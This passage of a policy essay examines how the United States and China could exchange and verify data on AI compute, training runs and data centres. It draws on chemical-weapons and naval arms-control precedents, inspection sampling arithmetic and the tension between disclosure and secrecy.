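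The most useful of these facts may be the number of chips at each site. Take an illustrative data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose that the training run gets 40 percent of their full speed. Over 90 days, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the site could perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

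On these assumptions, the declared chip count limits the size of the training run that the site could host in 90 days. If the operator hid another 10,000 chips there, it would conceal about 3 × 10^25 operations over that period, or a tenth of the declared capacity. The hidden chips alone would need 900 days to complete the largest run that the declared chips could finish in 90. A modest error in the count would therefore matter less than a data centre left out of the declaration.

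The cap depends on assumptions about utilisation, run length and chip speed. With perfect utilisation, the same chips could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 operations, and a run of 180 days would double either figure. The cap would also double if the chips were twice as fast as declared, so inspectors would have to check the type of chip as carefully as the number.

The calculation also shows how much computing an exemption would allow at undisclosed sites. Under the memorandum's two percent rule, a country with a million such chips could keep the locations of 20,000 of them secret, enough for about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Negotiators could decide whether that was tolerable by comparing it with the size of the training runs that worried them.

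A list of training runs would let each side compare the computing that developers reported with the capacity of their sites. Each entry could give the developer, the site, the dates and the total number of operations. If a developer declared one run of 2 × 10^26 operations at the example site, that run would account for about two-thirds of the site's capacity over the 90 days. The rest might have gone to answering users' requests, small experiments or an undeclared second run, and the other side could not tell which from the chip count. The developer's logs might show this, but they would also reveal a good deal about its research. Declaring runs only after they had finished would protect some of that information, but the other side would be warned later.

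Inspectors would check both lists. If they chose five of 50 declared sites at random each year, a site with a false count would have a one in ten chance of being inspected that year. They could improve those odds by using satellite images or other intelligence to pick the most suspicious sites.

Inspectors could check a random sample of racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) instead of every chip. If a tenth of the racks contained faster chips than the operator had declared, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those racks about 96 percent of the time. This works only if the inspectors choose the racks and can recognise the chips inside. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what equipment inspectors could bring, an issue that delayed the American inspectors in Russia in 1994.

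The two sides would also need to set a date for Phase II. The 1989 negotiators tied theirs to a treaty, but the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not preparing one. A fixed date, perhaps a year after the first exchange of data, would at least make stalling obvious.

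## Where does the comparison fail, and can the failures be repaired?

A fixed date for Phase II would not help if either government decided that opening its data centres was more dangerous than knowing little about its rival's. Governments have often made that judgement about weapons.

### Disclosure can help the rival

States keep paying for arms races even when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this happens because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. A team that checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could let inspectors in to prove that it was not cheating.

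They model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, the secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. The cheater loses the benefits of the agreement in either case, because the other side will notice the finished weapons. The chance of losing them in a given period is therefore:

λ + τ(1 − λ)

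If λ is 10 percent and τ is 30 percent, the chance is 37 percent. τ has to reach some minimum to deter cheating, and that minimum rises with the advantage the new weapons would bring. But τ also has a maximum, because more access gives the monitoring state more military information, and at some point it would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

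Iraq shows that obstructing inspections can be mistaken for hiding weapons. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A state may also resist inspections to hide weakness. Britain resisted them between the world wars partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". China could have the same worry about its stock of advanced chips.

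This calculation changes if the two sides exchange information without agreeing to any limits. The minimum transparency they need is much lower, because there are no limits to verify. The maximum they can safely allow is almost the same, because a data centre's secrets are just as useful to a rival whether or not a treaty caps its size. That leaves more room for agreement than in arms control, but the two sides also have less to gain, because they still have to pay for the race.

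*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects an undeclared training run can also find patterns in data that seemed harmless. A series of usage reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The host country must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data its rival has stored. It therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more cautious still. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) had already warned that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make arms control easier.

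Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required on-site inspections.

A partial remedy is to follow the 1989 sequence by beginning with coarse data and letting the host choose the first sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers another. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of other missiles. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants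 AI monitoring to have it. The host could also check what the equipment had recorded and kept. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that such filtering would work against a hostile state.

Rounded figures protect less than they seem to. If a government rounds its chip count to the nearest 100,000 and declares 1 million one year and 1.4 million the next, its rival can work out that the stock grew by between 29 and 53 percent. Rounding helps even less when the rough total is itself the secret, as it may be for China. These precautions should be enough for safety tests, incident notices and the first visits, but they are much weaker for total compute. Phase II would depend on filtering methods that nobody has yet shown to work against a state.

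### AI has no equivalent of a ton of nerve agent

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the Washington think tank R Street, says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, the unit negotiators used to limit battleships in 1922. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make a similar point in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by comparing AI with chemicals. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than detecting a substance.

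Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who separate two problems that people often lump together as "dual use". One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When they are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets each visit exposes. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

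Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor. Biotechnology is hard to monitor because the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Chemical weapons fall in between, because their ingredients and factories can look civilian but the finished weapons sat in a few military depots. AI software looks closer to biotechnology. Daley argues that large training clusters are easier to monitor because thousands of chips need power, cooling and networks.

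Governments could therefore count chips and data centres. These counts would be imperfect, but so were the 1989 totals for chemical agents. A ton of VX is far more lethal than a ton of mustard agent, so those totals meant little without a breakdown by chemical. A count of chips by type would be no cruder than a count of tons by chemical.

The bigger difference is that the size of a chip stockpile becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Nerve agent does not become more lethal in storage. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years the same chips could do work that would originally have taken eight times as many. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

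A treaty that sets a cap needs a threshold that will last, and James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, says that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set one like the payload and range figures used to control missile exports. An exchange of information needs only a definition of what each side must declare, which the two governments can revise at each round. A count of computing capacity would show each government how much the other had, but they would need safety tests and incident reports to learn what the other's models could do. Incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

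Past treaties also give some guidance on who should do the counting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, so using American and Chinese national teams would follow the usual pattern. But international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national teams, and the researchers think continuous monitoring suits AI best. They favour a new international body for a future multilateral treaty. Their figures cover what negotiators agreed to and don't measure how well it worked.

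### A government can lie or leave out a site

Suppose a government declares 20 data centres and gives a false chip count for one of them. Inspectors visit five different sites, chosen at random. The chance that they miss the false one is:

19/20 × 18/19 × 17/18 × 16/17 × 15/16 = 15/20 = 75 percent

Inspectors who visit five of the 20 sites, chosen at random, have a 25 percent chance of visiting the one the government lied about. If the government had spread the same lie over two sites, they would have a 45 percent chance of visiting at least one. If they drew five sites from the full list every year, their chance of visiting a single false site would reach 68 percent after four years. They could cover all 20 in that time by never repeating a visit, but by the last year the host would know exactly which five were left.

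As in 1989, inspectors would select sites at random from a declared list, so they would never visit a site missing from it. This gives a dishonest government a reason to move its hidden chips to an undeclared site. The most important activities may also be missing from the inventory, as the Soviet Union's work on new nerve agents was.

Critics of AI agreements base their case on this kind of deception. R Street cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built as it pleased, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which secretly ran a huge weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. R Street supports talks and crisis channels with China but opposes any US agreement that restricts American AI.

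Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts and institutions would hold the United States to an agreement limiting AI while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and that China wants limits because it is behind. They would rather deny China chips and manufacturing tools. Much of their argument does not apply to an exchange of information that leaves both sides free to build AI.

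| Argument against binding limits | Made by | Does it apply to an exchange without limits? |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side stops building while the cheater continues | Both | No, since neither side has to stop |
| One side can leave after the other has planned around the limits | R Street | Mostly no, though it would leave with the data it had received |
| China would use limits to slow the leader | Dodge and Hochberg | No |
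| Inspectors cannot tell permitted AI work from forbidden work | Both | Only in part, since they would be checking counts and records |
| A cheater learns more than it reveals | Dodge and Hochberg | Yes |
| Talks can drift into binding commitments | R Street | Yes |

The two governments could reduce the cheater's advantage by exchanging small sets of data at the same time and stopping if a set looked false. The honest side would then lose only what it had already handed over. But it would have to detect the false data, and it might be unable to challenge the figures without revealing its intelligence sources.

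The 1989 precedent supports R Street on the risk of drift toward a treaty. Baker and Shevardnadze signed the memorandum to speed up a ban, so a government that wants no AI treaty has reason to be wary of copying it. The two sides could state that the exchange commits neither of them to limits and let it expire unless both renew it. That would settle the legal question, but political pressure for a treaty might still grow.

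The historical cases are less damaging to verification than R Street suggests. Coe and Vaynman point out that Britain's Admiralty thought nobody could seriously doubt the number of another navy's ships. The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for over a decade without any inspections, and they ended because Japan left openly. The Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying case. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it had no formal inspections and relied heavily on states' own reports, and that it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme. A Phase I that never led to Phase II would have much the same weakness.

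Dodge and Hochberg also give evidence that chip records are unreliable. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. A Chinese declaration that included smuggled chips would amount to admitting the smuggling, so officials would be tempted to leave them out. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they say that no input to AI can be inspected. They call hardware the most visible part of the system, and the export controls they recommend depend on knowing where the chips go.

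To find undeclared sites, each government would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power, but several small ones sharing a training run would be harder to spot. The two governments could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to conceal sites from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The two governments could also restore the right to request visits to undeclared sites, which Washington and Moscow gave up before using it.

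These measures would make it risky to lie about a large, known data centre, but they would not reliably expose a small, secret one. That gap matters less for an exchange of information than it would for a ban, provided that neither government treats the other's list as complete. A government that relied on a false list would be worse off than if it had received none.

### Private owners, no treaty and a faster technology

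In 1989 each government owned the weapons it declared and could order depot commanders to admit inspectors. But private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI, and they guard it from one another as well as from foreign governments. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States has previously rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

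Phase I could avoid this problem by using volunteers, since the host could pick sites whose owners had agreed to a visit. Phase II would probably need laws that oblige companies to keep reliable records and admit inspectors. It would also need inspectors who understood what they saw. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could borrow specialists from companies, but a competitor's employee might then be inspecting the data centre.

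The lack of a treaty is harder to fix. The 1989 negotiators needed stockpile figures because they were trying to write a ban. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) noted that neither side agreed to slow anything down at the September 2026 summit. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Without a ban to negotiate, a US–China exchange would need some other purpose.

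Daley suggests reciprocal warning. Each side would declare its largest training runs in advance so that the other is not surprised. This makes sense if both expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a short lead will become permanent. A leader that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the US government acts on that belief, the American lead gives it a strong reason not to take part.

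There are also signs that the United States and China share an interest in warning each other. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by jacquesthibs (2026), Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that they had agreed to "joint guardrails". Earlier that week, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. Fear of losing control gives both governments a reason to exchange warnings, but a weaker one than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1989, when they were trying to finish a treaty.

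The difference in speed is easier to repair. The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and his co-authors estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A two-year delay like the one in Phase II could therefore span up to four cycles. The two governments could repeat a short declaration every six months and update the definitions each time. They would also have to test inspection methods quickly. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and suggests that AI experts start with short national or unofficial exercises.

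### Chinese fears of containment

Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American talk of safety is partly meant to hold China back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

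Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, made a more general version of the complaint. He told the Global Times that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages or constrain other countries' development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The newspaper tends to quote experts who follow the official line, but American export controls give the concern some basis.

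Some American arguments for dialogue are unlikely to reassure Beijing. In July, former US officials said that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Americans are suspicious of China's motives too. Lewis warns that China might negotiate to hamper US progress, and says that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

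If the two countries exchanged data without agreeing to limits on AI development, neither would need to fear that the agreement could directly slow it down. But China could still fear that Washington would use China's compute figures to tighten export controls. American officials could promise not to, but China could not check whether they kept the promise, and officials cannot forget what they have read. This is another reason to start by exchanging data on safety tests and incidents and leave total compute until later.

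Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University takes a similar approach. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he writes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term, and recommends cooperating in less sensitive areas. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he suggests that the two governments name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notice and have officials and technical experts meet regularly. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other in a crisis. Neither man proposes counting chips or admitting inspectors.
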